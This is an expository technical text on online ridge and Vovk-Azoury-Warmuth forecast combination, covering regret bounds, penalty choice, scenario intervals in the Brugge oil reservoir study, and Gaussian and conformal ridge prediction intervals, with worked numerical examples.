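Ouhamma, Maillard and Perchet (2021), in *Stochastic Online Linear Regression*, compared ridge and VAW on random data with fixed true weights and independent noise. In one simulation they drew 200 sets of five predictors, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, used λ = 1 and averaged over 100 repetitions. The two methods performed about equally well. The worst-case proof for ridge replaces every squared error with $4B^2$, but in the simulation ridge's errors soon shrank to the size of the noise. The proof for VAW drops the negative term above, which in the simulation cancelled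 most of the positive one.

They still recommend VAW, but on the grounds that it is less sensitive to the penalty. Their high-probability bound for ridge contains an extra factor, $(X^2/\lambda)/\ln(1+X^2/\lambda)$, where X is now the length of the longest predictor vector. The factor is about 1.4 when $\lambda=X^2$ and about 145 when λ is a thousandth of that. In simulations with four penalties, ridge's early errors also depended heavily on λ, while VAW's depended on it much less. The difference faded once the predictor vectors covered every direction, so it matters mainly for short records or for models that nearly duplicate one another.

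### Removing the penalty term from the bound

The term $\lambda|u|^2$ becomes infinite if the bound has to cover weights of any size. Gaillard and colleagues asked how far a forecaster can avoid this. With λ = 1/T, VAW has a regret of about $2NB^2\ln T$ against all weights, plus terms that depend on the base forecasts. If the forecaster knows the matrix $\sum_t m_tm_t'$ for the whole period in advance, as with simulations that have already run to the end of the period, a penalty built from that matrix reduces the regret to at most $NB^2(1+\ln(1+T/N))$. They also found that VAW with λ = 0 has a regret of $NB^2\ln T$ plus a constant, but the constant can be very large when the base forecasts are nearly collinear.

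No method can guarantee a much smaller regret. Gaillard and colleagues proved that any forecaster, even one who knows all the base forecasts in advance, has a regret of at least $NB^2(\ln T-3-\ln N-\ln\ln T)$ on some records. Roughly, estimating N weights from t observations adds an error proportional to N/t, and these errors sum to N ln T. For ten models the lower bound is negative until T reaches about 1,500, so it doesn't constrain short records.

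They left open whether a forecaster who sees the base forecasts one step at a time could have logarithmic regret against weights of any size, whatever the base forecasts. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is possible with one base forecast but not with two or more, because an opponent who chooses each new set of base forecasts in response to past outcomes can force a regret of nearly $B^2$ per step. The VAW bound still holds on those data, so the weights that beat the forecaster by this much must be very large, with a sum of squares of the order of T/λ. A forecaster who only wants to match weights of moderate size loses little by keeping the penalty term.

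### The guarantee against the simple average

The simple average has a sum of squared weights of only 1/N, so the penalty term nearly vanishes, and VAW's total squared error exceeds that of the simple average by at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}+NB^2\ln\Big(1+\frac{TX^2}{\lambda}\Big).$$

Dividing by T gives the largest possible excess per step. With B = X = λ = 1 the results are:

| Number of models N | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
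|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 104 | 4.8 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

For 104 models and 127 steps, the size of one of the reservoir data sets, the figure is about 4. The guarantee is then uninformative, because always forecasting 0 gives a squared error of at most 1 per step. For clipped ridge, the logarithmic part is four times as large, so ten models over 1,000 steps give 0.28 instead of 0.07.

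Even an excess of 0.07 is large if the forecasts are good. Suppose the simple average has an RMSE of 0.1, a tenth of the largest possible outcome. Its mean squared error is 0.01, and the bound would allow VAW a mean squared error eight times as large. With ten models, the allowed excess falls below 0.01 only after about 9,100 steps, or 25 years of daily forecasts.

These bounds are large partly because they use λ = 1. Equal weights have such a small sum of squares that a much larger λ adds little to the penalty. With λ = 92, the bound for ten models and 1,000 steps falls from 0.07 to 0.034, and with λ = 1,110 the bound for 104 models and 127 steps falls from 4 to 0.17. However, a larger λ weakens the guarantee against uneven weights. Putting all the weight on one model gives a sum of squares of 1, so with λ = 1,110 and 127 steps the penalty adds about 8.7 per step, and the bound is again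 too large to be informative.

Zhdanov and Vovk also give a bound for plain ridge that needs no clipping and no limit on the outcomes. The leverage can never exceed $NX^2/\lambda$, so no denominator in the identity exceeds $1+NX^2/\lambda$. If L is the total squared error of the simple average, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2\le\Big(1+\frac{NX^2}{\lambda}\Big)\Big(L+\frac{\lambda}{N}\Big).$$

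The right side is smallest at $\lambda=NX\sqrt L$, where it equals $(\sqrt L+X)^2$. In terms of RMSE,

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{ridge}}\le\text{RMSE}_{\text{average}}+\frac{X}{\sqrt T}.$$

The bound no longer depends on the number of models. If X = 1 and the simple average has an RMSE of 0.1, ridge's RMSE is at most 0.13 over 1,000 steps and at most 0.19 over 127 steps. The required penalties are about 32 for ten models over 1,000 steps and about 117 for 104 models over 127 steps. For records of ordinary length, this guarantee is much more useful than the logarithmic one. But the forecaster doesn't know L in advance, and a penalty ten times too large or too small raises the 1,000-step bound from 0.13 to 0.21. The guarantee also compares ridge only with the simple average, which anyone can use without a regression. For a comparison with the best single model among 104, the same calculation gives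 a bound 0.9 above that model's RMSE over 127 steps.

Another way to tighten the bound is to replace the 0 in VAW's invented observation with a better guess. Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2024), in *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting*, allow any guess that is available before the outcome. In the bound, the largest squared error of the guess then takes the place of $B^2$. The simple average is an obvious guess, and with it the forecast becomes

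$$\frac{\hat y_t+h_t\,\bar m_t}{1+h_t},$$

where $\bar m_t$ is the average of the base forecasts. When the leverage is low this is close to ridge, and when it is high it is close to the simple average. At step 3 of the two-model example it gives 1.56, between 1.60 and 1.50. If the simple average never misses by more than 0.3, the bound for ten models, 1,000 steps and λ = 1 falls from 0.07 to about 0.006 per step.

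### When the best weights change

All these bounds compare ridge with weights that stay fixed throughout the record. Jacobsen and Cutkosky give a simple case in which even the best fixed weight does badly. The only base forecast always equals 1, and the outcome is −1 for the first half of the record and +1 for the second. VAW forecasts roughly the average of past outcomes, so it quickly settles near −1 and then takes the whole second half to climb back to 0. Over 1,000 steps with λ = 1, its total squared error is about 1,002. The best fixed weight is 0, with a total of 1,000, so VAW has a regret of about 2, well within its guarantee. A forecaster who switched the weight from −1 to +1 halfway would have had no error.

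Their remedy multiplies the old sums in A and b by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, at each step. They prove a bound on the regret against a sequence of weights that may change. With a suitable γ, the bound is of the order of the larger of $N\ln T$ and $\sqrt{NPT}$, where P measures how much the comparison weights change. They also prove that no method can improve on this order, and show how to learn the discount factor as the data arrive. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction with Applications to Curved Losses* (2026) derives the same bound for a given discount factor by a more general argument.

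Forgetting old data adds a term to the bound that grows in proportion to the length of the record. With VAW's guess of 0, this term is $N\ln(1/\gamma)\sum_t y_t^2$. For ten models, outcomes of size 1 and γ = 0.99, which gives a memory of roughly 100 steps, it comes to 0.10 per step. Forgetting is worthwhile only if the weights change enough to make up for this term.

### When there is no limit on the outcomes

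The VAW bound holds for any outcomes, but its logarithmic term is proportional to $B^2$, where B is the largest absolute outcome in the record. If 999 outcomes lie between −1 and 1 and one is 10, this term is a hundred times larger than it would be with B = 1. With normal noise, the largest absolute outcome grows slowly as T increases, and Ouhamma and colleagues point out that this turns the ln T in the bound into $(\ln T)^2$.

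Recent work on combining forecasts with unbounded errors mostly compares the combined forecast with the best single model rather than with all weight vectors. *Online Algorithm for Aggregating Experts' Predictions with Unbounded Quadratic Loss* (Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev, 2025) uses exponential weights with a learning rate that adapts to the largest loss so far. For $N$ models, its regret is at most $4(2\ln N+1)$ times the largest squared error that any model makes, or about 22 times that error for ten models. The bound doesn't depend directly on $T$, but one very bad forecast by a single model can make it too large to be useful.

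Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025) show in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* that the largest loss, which theorists usually treat as a minor addition to a regret bound, can be the dominant part when losses have heavy tails. Heavy tails mean that extreme values are fairly common. Their algorithms avoid this term, with a sharper version for squared error, and assume only a limit on the average squared loss, which makes the guarantees partly probabilistic.

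A combined forecast can compare well with the best single model and still be poor, since the simple average often beats every model it combines. The forecaster can include the simple average as an extra base forecast, so that it counts as one of the single models.

### When no fixed weights are good

Regret can be small because the best fixed weights also predict poorly. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026) gives an example in which the only base forecast alternates between 1 and 2 while the outcome is always 1. The best fixed weight is 0.6, which leaves errors that alternate between 0.4 and −0.2 and a mean squared error of 0.1. VAW does about as well in the long run, but its squared error is above 0.16 at every odd step. Clipping its forecasts to the range from −1 to 1 doesn't help at those steps, because they are already below 1.

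If the forecaster instead clips the base forecast itself, the clipped forecast equals 1 every time and is always correct. When it is added as a second base forecast, the weights (0, 1) produce no error, and the VAW bound with λ = 1 limits the total squared error over 1,000 steps to about 16, compared with about 100 before.

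## Closed-form bounds on long-range combined forecasts

All the guarantees above assume that the forecaster learns each outcome before issuing the next forecast, but an engineer planning an oil field needs forecasts for several years at once. Sequential ridge cannot produce these directly, because its weights for month 90 depend on the outcomes of months 85 to 89, which are unknown in month 84.

Deswarte and colleagues faced this problem in their reservoir study. Their base forecasts come from simulations that run to the end of the planning period, so every $m_t$ is available from the start and only the outcomes are missing. The simplest solution is to freeze the weights at their latest values and apply them to all the later base forecasts. This gives one forecast per month but doesn't show how much it depends on the outcomes still to come. *Aggregating Strategies for Long-term Forecasting*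 (2018) treats the related case of always forecasting D steps ahead, and proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for one of its algorithms. In that setting outcomes keep arriving D steps late, whereas in the reservoir problem none arrive for three and a half years.

Deswarte and colleagues run the combination method on every scenario they consider plausible, where a scenario is a complete sequence of invented outcomes for the forecast period. Within each scenario, the method updates its weights after each outcome as if that outcome were real and issues a combined forecast for every step. The scenario interval for a step runs from the lowest to the highest combined forecast across all scenarios.

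### Building the scenario set

Let n be the last step with a known outcome. To decide which futures are plausible, Deswarte and colleagues find the lowest and highest average change per step, a and b, over any ten consecutive steps across the past outcomes and every model's simulated path over the forecast period. Both can be negative, for instance when a well's output only declines. At k steps after n, the scenario set allows every value from $y_n+ka$ to $y_n+kb$, forming a cone that starts at $y_n$ and widens steadily.

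Without the averaging, one abrupt event would set the slope. The largest one-step change in Deswarte and colleagues' data for producing wells is a pressure drop of 1,308 psi (pounds per square inch). Even averaged over ten steps, an isolated drop that large gives a slope of −131 psi per step, and a cone with that slope, starting from a pressure of 2,380 psi, extends below zero within 19 steps. Deswarte and colleagues treat the cone as a first guess and suggest trimming it with physical limits, such as a maximum oil rate.

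The cone becomes wide even for quiet series. If the extreme slopes are −5 and +5 psi per month, the cone is 430 psi wide after 43 months. For comparison, all the pressures observed at the ten injection wells over ten years lie within 481 psi of each other.

The scenario set also includes paths that jump from the bottom of the cone in one month to the top in the next, because each invented outcome can take any value in its range regardless of its neighbours. Such jumps are far steeper than the slopes that define the cone. Including these paths makes the intervals wider than they need to be, but treating the ranges as independent keeps the ridge formula simple.

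### The ends of the ridge interval

Write $z_s$ for the invented outcome at step s. Ridge's forecast for a later step t uses the known outcomes up to step n and the invented ones from n + 1 to t − 1:

$$\hat y_t(z)=m_t'A_{t-1}^{-1}\Big(b_n+\sum_{s=n+1}^{t-1}z_sm_s\Big)=m_t'A_{t-1}^{-1}b_n+\sum_{s=n+1}^{t-1}c_sz_s,\qquad c_s=m_t'A_{t-1}^{-1}m_s .$$

The matrix $A_{t-1}$ contains only λ and the base forecasts, which the forecaster already has, so it is the same in every scenario. The invented outcomes enter only through b, and the forecast is linear in them. Suppose each $z_s$ can take any value from $l_s$ to $u_s$. The forecast is then highest when $z_s$ equals $u_s$ wherever $c_s$ is positive and $l_s$ wherever it is negative, and lowest in the opposite case. The scenario interval is therefore

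$$m_t'A_{t-1}^{-1}b_n+\sum_{s=n+1}^{t-1}c_s\,\frac{l_s+u_s}{2}\;\pm\;\sum_{s=n+1}^{t-1}|c_s|\,\frac{u_s-l_s}{2}.$$

Both bounds are exact because some scenario reaches each of them. Calculating the bounds for a forecast period of 43 steps takes 903 coefficients in total, whereas trying every combination of extreme outcomes for the last step alone would take about 4.4 trillion runs.

Deswarte's doctoral thesis, *Linear regression and learning* (2018), introduced this kind of interval forecast, which needs neither intermediate outcomes nor a probability model. Deswarte and colleagues mention a closed form for ridge but omit it because it is not easy to describe, and refer to chapter 5 of the thesis. The formula above follows directly from their definitions of ridge and the scenario set.

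In the two-model example with λ = 1, suppose that the outcomes of steps 1 and 2 are known, that $z_3$ lies between 1 and 3, and that the base forecasts for step 4 are $m_4=(0,2)$. Then

$$A_3=\begin{pmatrix}10&6\\6&7\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat y_4(z)=\frac{20-4z_3}{34}.$$

The interval runs from 8/34 to 16/34, or about 0.24 to 0.47. A higher outcome at step 3 lowers the combined forecast for step 4. Model 1's forecast at step 3 was 2 and model 2's was 1, so a higher outcome moves weight away from model 2, the only model with a nonzero forecast at step 4.

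Frozen weights are a special case. If every invented outcome equals ridge's own forecast, there is no error to correct and the weights stay at $w_{n+1}$. The forecast in any scenario can therefore be written as

$$\hat y_t(z)=w_{n+1}'m_t+\sum_{s=n+1}^{t-1}c_s\,(z_s-w_{n+1}'m_s),$$

the frozen-weight forecast plus a correction for each surprise. In the example the frozen weights (0.7, 0.2) give 0.4 for step 4, and each unit by which $z_3$ exceeds 1.6 lowers this by 0.118. The scenarios add no information about the future. They only show how far the weights could move.

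With two unseen outcomes, the unrealistic jumps begin to affect the interval. Let the cone allow changes of 0 to 2 per step, so that $z_4$ lies between 1 and 5, and let $m_5=(2,1)$. The forecast for step 5 is $(72+30z_3-4z_4)/74$, and the interval runs from 1.11 to 2.14. The lower end requires an outcome of 1 at step 3 and 5 at step 4, a rise of 4 in one step. A forecaster can exclude such paths by writing each invented outcome as $y_n$ plus the changes so far, and limiting each change to the range from a to b. The forecast is still linear in the changes, and the coefficient of each change is the sum of the $c_s$ from that step onward. Here the coefficients are 26/74 and −4/74, and the interval narrows to 1.22 to 2.03.

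The formula requires base forecasts that do not react to the outcomes and a penalty that stays fixed, and these conditions often fail outside physical simulation. An economist who will revise next year's forecast after seeing this year's growth does not know $m_t$ in advance. If $m_t$ varies with the scenario, so does A, and the combined forecast is no longer linear in the outcomes. The usual rule picks λ from past losses, so in a scenario λ depends on the hypothetical outcomes. Taking the lowest and highest ends over all penalties on the grid gives an interval that is certain to contain every forecast, but on a grid up to $10^{30}$, like the one in the reservoir study, the interval always extends to practically zero. Windows and discounting do not break the formula, because they weight past steps by age and leave the forecast linear.

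### How the penalty controls the width

The same example for step 5 with other penalties gives these intervals:

| Penalty λ | Lower end | Upper end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 2.35 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.14 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.018 |

For large λ, the inverse of A is close to the identity matrix divided by λ, so every $c_s$ is close to $m_t'm_s/\lambda$ and shrinks toward zero as λ grows. The centre of the interval shrinks at the same rate. With λ = 100, the interval is narrow, but all of it lies far below the two base forecasts for step 5, which are 2 and 1. The interval is narrow because the weights barely respond to the data, so its width does not mean that the future is more certain.

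The width need not fall steadily either. For step 4 of the example, $c_3$ is negative for λ < 3 and positive for λ > 3. At λ = 3 the interval is the single point 0.5, because $z_3$ then changes only model 1's weight, and model 1's forecast for step 4 is zero.

A very small penalty causes the opposite problem. Simulated reservoirs change slowly, so the base forecasts in neighbouring months are often almost identical. If $m_t$ equals $m_{t-1}$, the ridge forecast moves a share h/(1 + h) of the way from the previous forecast to the last outcome, where h is the leverage at step t − 1. That share is the coefficient of the last invented outcome. With a leverage of 9, the forecast moves 90 percent of the way to the scenario's outcome, and the interval is nearly as wide as the cone. With a leverage of 0.01, it moves 1 percent of the way. Leverage is high when λ is small and there are more models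 than past outcomes, as there were in the reservoir study.

The leverage also limits the width in general. The squared coefficients $c_s$ for a given step sum to at most $h_t$, so the half-width is at most $\sqrt{h_t \sum_s \left((u_s-l_s)/2\right)^2}$. This bound is loose. For step 5 with λ = 1 it is 1.42, while the actual half-width is 0.51. But a forecaster can compute the leverages for the whole period on the first day and see where the weights will be unreliable.

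### Why exponential weights allow only an outer bound

Exponentially weighted averaging has no formula of this kind. In a scenario, the weight of model j is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\eta L_j+\eta\sum_{s=n+1}^{t-1}(2z_sm_{j,s}-m_{j,s}^2)\Big),$$

where $L_j$ is the model's known loss up to step n and the terms in $z_s^2$ have cancelled because they are the same for every model. Raising $z_s$ slightly changes the combined forecast at a rate of 2η times the covariance, computed with the current weights, between the models' forecasts for step s and their forecasts for step t. The sign of that covariance can change as the weights change, so the extreme forecasts need not occur at extreme outcomes.

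Three models are enough to show it. Suppose they have equal past losses, forecast 0, 1 and 2 for an unseen step, and forecast 0, 1 and 0 for the step after. With η = 1, an outcome of 0 or of 2 gives a combined forecast of 0.27, while an outcome of 1, halfway between, gives 0.58. Checking only the ends of the range would miss more than half of the largest forecast. (With two models the covariance cannot change sign, so the ends do suffice. In the two-model example they give an interval of 0.01 to 0.54 for step 4.)

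Deswarte and colleagues therefore compute, step by step, a set that is certain to contain every weight vector the scenarios can produce, and take the lowest and highest forecasts over that set. The resulting interval contains the true scenario interval but may be wider. They give no interval method for the lasso.

### What the interval guarantees

Scenario intervals contain combined forecasts, not outcomes, although they look like prediction intervals on a chart. If the real outcomes up to step t − 1 stay within the cone, they form one of the scenarios, so the interval for step t contains the forecast that ridge with the same λ would have made with those outcomes included in its data. The outcome $y_t$ can still fall outside the interval. In step 4 of the two-model example, the interval is 0.24 to 0.47 while the cone allows outcomes from 1 to 5, so every outcome in the cone lies outside the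 interval.

The intervals give a weak guarantee. Each interval contains the forecast that sequential ridge would have made, so the outcome is no further from the interval than from that forecast. The root mean squared distance from outcome to interval over the forecast period is therefore at most ridge's one-step RMSE for the same period, and at most a quarter of the outcomes lie further from their intervals than twice that RMSE. However, the forecaster doesn't know this RMSE in advance, and the guarantee fails if the real outcomes leave the cone.

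*Robust model aggregation for production forecasting of oil and gas*, a set of slides by Stoltz, Deswarte and colleagues on the same study, notes that interval forecasts are standard with a probability model and much less clear without one. The cone is built from the largest past movements and assigns no probability to the paths inside it, so the calculation cannot give the share of outcomes that should fall within the interval.

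### The Brugge reservoir: forecasts one month ahead

Deswarte and colleagues tested both one-step forecasts and scenario intervals on the Brugge field, a benchmark modelled on North Sea oil reservoirs. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, built a geological model of the field with 20 million blocks, reduced it to 450,000 blocks and simulated ten years of production to serve as the observations. TNO also supplied 104 coarser models of about 60,000 blocks each. These differ in properties such as porosity, permeability and rock type, and together represent what a company might believe about the field before producing from it. Simulating each model gave the 104 base forecasts.

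The field has 20 producing wells, which open one after another during the first 20 months, and ten wells that later inject water. A producing well closes when water makes up 90 percent of its output. The 70 series to forecast are the pressure at the bottom of each of the 30 wells and the oil and water rates of the 20 producers. The ten years are divided into 127 steps of about a month. The study combines the models separately for each series.

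This test is easier than a real field would be. The observations follow the same flow equations and production rules as the base forecasts, so the models may misrepresent the rock but have no shared errors in the physics or the operating plan.

The one-step test compares ridge, the lasso and exponential weights by their RMSE over steps 32 to 127, leaving out the first quarter as a learning period. The benchmarks for each series are the best of the 104 models and the best fixed convex combination of them, both chosen in hindsight. Ridge usually came close to the best convex combination, and exponential weights to the best single model. Deswarte and colleagues consider this perfectly in line with the theoretical guarantees, which cover all convex weights for ridge and single models for exponential weights. The ranking does agree with the guarantees, but with a data set of this size the bounds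 are too loose to explain such small errors.

Ridge's few disastrous errors were on the pressures at two producing wells and the water rates at two others. Ridge reacted quickly when a series changed, which helped at several wells, but it also overreacted to sudden events, such as water reaching a well or the well being closed. Exponential weights took longer to abandon a simulation that had been doing well, but never made errors that large. The lasso was slightly more accurate than ridge on all series except the oil rate at one well. It did well on the producers, as exponential weights did, and on injection pressure, as ridge did, but it has no guarantee like ridge's.

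The study presents these errors as bar charts. Judging from the average month-to-month changes and their spread, repeating last month's value would have an RMSE of roughly 13 psi for injection wells, 18 psi for producers, 43 barrels a day for oil and 33 for water, excluding months when a well opens or closes. In the slides, the charts for exponential weights and the best single model have scales that reach 20 psi for injection wells, 250 psi for producers, 120 barrels for oil and 600 barrels for water. Some of the large errors must come from openings and closures, which these estimates leave out. Still, a forecast of no change would compete well with these methods on many series, and the charts include neither that forecast nor the simple average.

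### The Brugge reservoir: three and a half years ahead

For the long-range test, Deswarte and colleagues treated the outcomes of steps 1 to 84 as known and computed intervals for steps 85 to 127. They made several practical adjustments to the scenario intervals before reporting them.

The ridge combination excluded every model whose RMSE over the first 84 steps was more than ten times the best model's, for accuracy and numerical stability. The exponentially weighted combination used all 104 models.

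They also gave the intervals a minimum width to allow for measurement noise. They looked for calm stretches, in which an observation lies within 150 psi or 150 barrels a day of all the observations up to 15 steps before and after it. They defined $\sigma_{\max}$ as the largest gap in those stretches between an observation and the average of the five observations centred on it. They widened any interval that extended less than $\sigma_{\max}$ on each side of its centre to that size, and left wider intervals unchanged. With $\sigma_{\max}=0.3$, the step-4 interval in the two-model example would grow from 0.24–0.47 to 0.05–0.65, while the step-5 interval, which already extends 0.51 on each side, would stay the same.

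Finally, they shifted the intervals to remove the method's error at the start of the period, which would otherwise carry over to every later step. For exponential weights, the shift is the error at the first forecast step. For ridge, it is the average error over that step and the four before it. Taken literally, both shifts use the outcome at the first forecast step, which the forecaster doesn't have yet, so in practice they would have to rely on the last known steps.

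On some series, the intervals are much narrower than the cone and still contain most of the observations. But Deswarte and colleagues picked λ and η by hand, weighing the width of the intervals against the share of future observations inside them. A forecaster at step 84 could not do this, because it requires the outcomes of steps 85 to 127. The researchers say these good results only hint at what the method could do with a proper rule for choosing λ and η. The evidence consists of charts of selected series, and the intervals were tuned on the same observations used to judge them, so they are little guide to how the method would perform on the next field.

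On other series, no parameter value helped. With a small λ, the intervals covered almost the whole cone, and as λ grew, they narrowed around the wrong values. For the pressure at one injection well, the interval was satisfactory for about 600 days, until the observations moved outside the range of the simulations. For the oil rate at well P19 and the water rate at well P14, the observations followed a different trend from the simulations.

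Ridge had good results for well P19 one month ahead, when it could adjust its weights as soon as the oil rate changed course. Over three and a half years, there are no new outcomes to adjust to. The invented outcomes can pull the weights in many directions, but they don't favour the direction the field took. The forecast depends on models that were accurate in the first 84 steps, and if those models become inaccurate later, the method cannot detect this.

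The shift also changes the effect of a large penalty. Without the shift, ridge's interval collapses onto zero, an absurd forecast for an injection pressure that never fell below 2,007 psi. The errors just before the forecast period then equal minus the observations, so subtracting their average moves the interval up to the average of the last five observations. The noise floor keeps the interval from closing completely. In this limit the 104 simulations have no effect, and the result is a flat line at the recent level with a band of fixed width around it. For a series that barely moves, such a band can contain most of the future observations even if the weights have no skill. A fair test of the ridge intervals would have to check whether they do better than this band.

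## Ridge intervals with a stated coverage

A scenario interval has no stated probability of containing the outcome, but two other closed-form intervals for ridge forecasts do. The Gaussian interval assumes normal noise. The conformal ridge interval assumes only that the order of the observations carries no information.

### The Gaussian interval

Koehler's Bayesian derivation of ridge, with normally distributed weights and independent normal noise of variance σ², already contains an interval. After t − 1 outcomes, the remaining uncertainty about the weights has the covariance matrix $\sigma^2A_{t-1}^{-1}$. It adds $m_t'(\sigma^2A_{t-1}^{-1})m_t=\sigma^2h_t$ to the variance of the next outcome, and the noise adds σ². The interval is therefore

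$$\hat y_t\;\pm\;z_{\varepsilon/2}\,\sigma\sqrt{1+h_t},$$

where ε is the permitted miss rate and $z_{\varepsilon/2}$ is a normal quantile, 1.645 for a 90 percent interval and 1.96 for a 95 percent one.

In the two-model example the leverage at step 3 is 0.7, so the width factor is √1.7, or about 1.30. Learning the weights therefore makes the interval about 30 percent wider than it would be with known weights. At steps 1 and 2 the factors were 2.45 and 1.83.

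The forecaster also needs a value for σ. If the model is right, the scaled errors $(y_t-\hat y_t)/\sqrt{1+h_t}$ are independent with variance σ², so the average of their squares estimates σ². By the ridge identity, the sum of these squares is the minimum of the penalised loss. In the example, this minimum is 0.70 over two steps, so σ ≈ 0.59 and the 90 percent interval is 1.60 ± 1.27, or 0.33 to 2.87. An estimate of σ from only two outcomes is very imprecise. Replacing the normal quantile with that of a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom accounts for this and widens the interval to −0.65 to 3.85.

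A large penalty shrinks the scenario interval around the wrong value, but this interval stays wide. With λ = 100, the forecast for step 3 falls to 0.13, but the poor fit raises the estimate of σ to 1.52, so the 90 percent interval runs from −2.43 to 2.69.

Burnaev and Vovk (2014), in *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression*, note that when the assumptions hold, the interval with known σ has exactly the stated coverage for any given past record and current base forecasts, and that no shorter interval does. But the assumptions are strong. The penalty λ must equal the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the weights, and a forecaster who picks λ from a grid has no reason to think it does. The noise must also have the same variance at every step, and the true weights must never change.

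Classical least squares makes no assumption about the size of the weights, but it needs a longer record. With K predictors and a constant, its interval is infinitely wide until observation K + 3 (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2005, *On-line predictive linear regression*). With the 104 reservoir models, that would be step 107 of 127.

### Conformal ridge: testing every possible outcome

Conformal prediction turns the problem around. It asks of each possible outcome whether it would look out of place among the observations so far, and the interval consists of the values that would not. Nouretdinov, Melluish and Vovk (2001) applied this to ridge in *Ridge Regression Confidence Machine*. For a candidate value y of the unknown outcome $y_t$, the procedure is:

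1. Add the pair $(m_t,y)$ to the record as if it were a real observation.
2. Fit ridge to all t pairs and compute the t residuals.
3. Compute p(y), the share of the t residuals that are at least as large in absolute value as the residual of the new pair. (The new pair counts itself, so p(y) is at least 1/t.)
4. Keep y if p(y) is greater than ε.

Taken literally, this requires one regression for every real number. Ridge avoids that because its weights are linear in the outcomes, so each residual has the form $a_i+b_iy$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend only on λ, the base forecasts and the known outcomes. The value of p(y) can change only where $|a_i+b_iy|=|a_t+b_ty|$ for some past observation i, which happens at no more than two points per observation. The forecaster computes and sorts these points, of which there are at most 2(t − 1), then counts the residuals that determine p(y) in each interval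 between them. Vovk and colleagues give the computation time as order t log t when the number of models is limited.

At step 3 of the two-model example, with λ = 1, the three residuals are

$$e_1=\frac{36-14y}{34},\qquad e_2=\frac{3-4y}{34},\qquad e_3=\frac{20y-32}{34}.$$

In absolute value, the first is at least as large as the third when y lies between −0.67 and 2.00, and the second is when y lies between 1.46 and 1.81. So p(y) is 1 on the inner range, 2/3 on the rest of the outer range and 1/3 everywhere else. With ε = 1/3, the interval is −0.67 to 2.00 and its guaranteed coverage is two thirds. For any smaller ε, p(y) exceeds ε everywhere, so the interval is the whole real line.

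### What the coverage statement requires

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the t pairs of base forecasts and outcome is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes the probabilities for the next.

If the pairs are exchangeable, the newest residual is equally likely to have any rank among the t residuals, because ridge treats all the pairs alike. With 20 observations, the newest residual has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so an interval that excludes the outcome only in that case covers it with a probability of at least 95 percent. The guarantee holds for any number of observations, any noise distribution and any fixed λ, even if no weighted sum of the base forecasts describes the outcomes.

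Vovk and colleagues prove a stronger result for step-by-step forecasting. With random tie-breaking, misses at different steps are independent, so their frequency settles near ε. Over 1,000 steps at ε = 0.1, a forecaster should expect 100 misses and would rarely see more than 120.

A finite interval with guaranteed coverage 1 − ε needs at least 1/ε observations, counting the new one, so 90 percent coverage needs ten and 99 percent needs 100. Some software returns finite intervals with fewer. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited thirteen packages and found two forecasting libraries that cover only 63 percent at a 90 percent target with their default of two calibration windows. With two past errors, a finite interval can guarantee coverage of only two thirds.

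The stated coverage is an average over all the records that might have occurred and all base forecasts, so the actual coverage can be 97 percent on ordinary days and 70 percent when the models disagree. The Gaussian interval gives a stronger guarantee here if its model is true.

A poor penalty makes the conformal interval wider without reducing its coverage. With λ = 100, the two-thirds interval in the example grows from [−0.67, 2.00] to [−1.92, 2.00]. Trying several penalties and reporting the narrowest interval is a form of cherry-picking. *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Kuchibhotla, 2021) studies this practice for split conformal prediction, a simpler variant that fits the model on one part of the data and ranks errors on another. In that setting, choosing the narrowest interval leaves only approximate coverage. Recomputing the chosen interval on a third part of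 the data restores the exact guarantee but makes the interval slightly wider. The proof also does not apply to the usual rule of choosing λ by its running total of past losses, because those totals depend on the order of the observations.

### The cost in width

Burnaev and Vovk asked how much width a forecaster loses by using conformal ridge when the Gaussian model happens to be true. Their version ranks the signed residuals, leaving a chance of ε/2 on each side. Except in unusual cases, which disappear as the record grows, the upper end is then

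$$\hat y_t+(1+h_t)\cdot\Big(\text{the } k\text{-th smallest of } \frac{y_i-w_t'm_i}{1+c_i}\Big),\qquad k=\lceil(1-\varepsilon/2)\,t\rceil,$$

where $c_i=m_i'A_{t-1}^{-1}m_t$ is the amount by which one extra unit in the past outcome $y_i$ would raise the current forecast. The lower end is analogous. The formula takes the place of the search over candidates, but the interval is finite only from 2/ε observations onward.

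They proved that the gap between the conformal and Gaussian ends shrinks in proportion to 1/√t and is, in the limit, normally distributed around zero. For a 90 percent interval, their variance formula gives the gap a standard deviation of about 1.9σ/√t to 2.1σ/√t. That is about 0.2σ at 100 observations and 0.06σ at 1,000, compared with a half-width of 1.645σ for the Gaussian interval. For a 99 percent interval, the standard deviation rises to nearly 5σ/√t. The conformal interval is therefore not systematically wider in the limit, but its ends are noisier because they depend on the few largest residuals, while the Gaussian formula with a known σ does not have to estimate the tails.

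These results hold for long records and a fixed number of models. For short records, Vovk and colleagues ran a simulation with 600 observations and 100 predictors, ten of which mattered much more than the others. The classical least-squares interval was infinite until observation 103. The conformal interval could use just the ten important predictors at first without losing its guarantee. It was finite from observation 20 at the 95 percent level, but only from observation 200 at 99.5 percent. Soon after these thresholds, the intervals had very similar widths.

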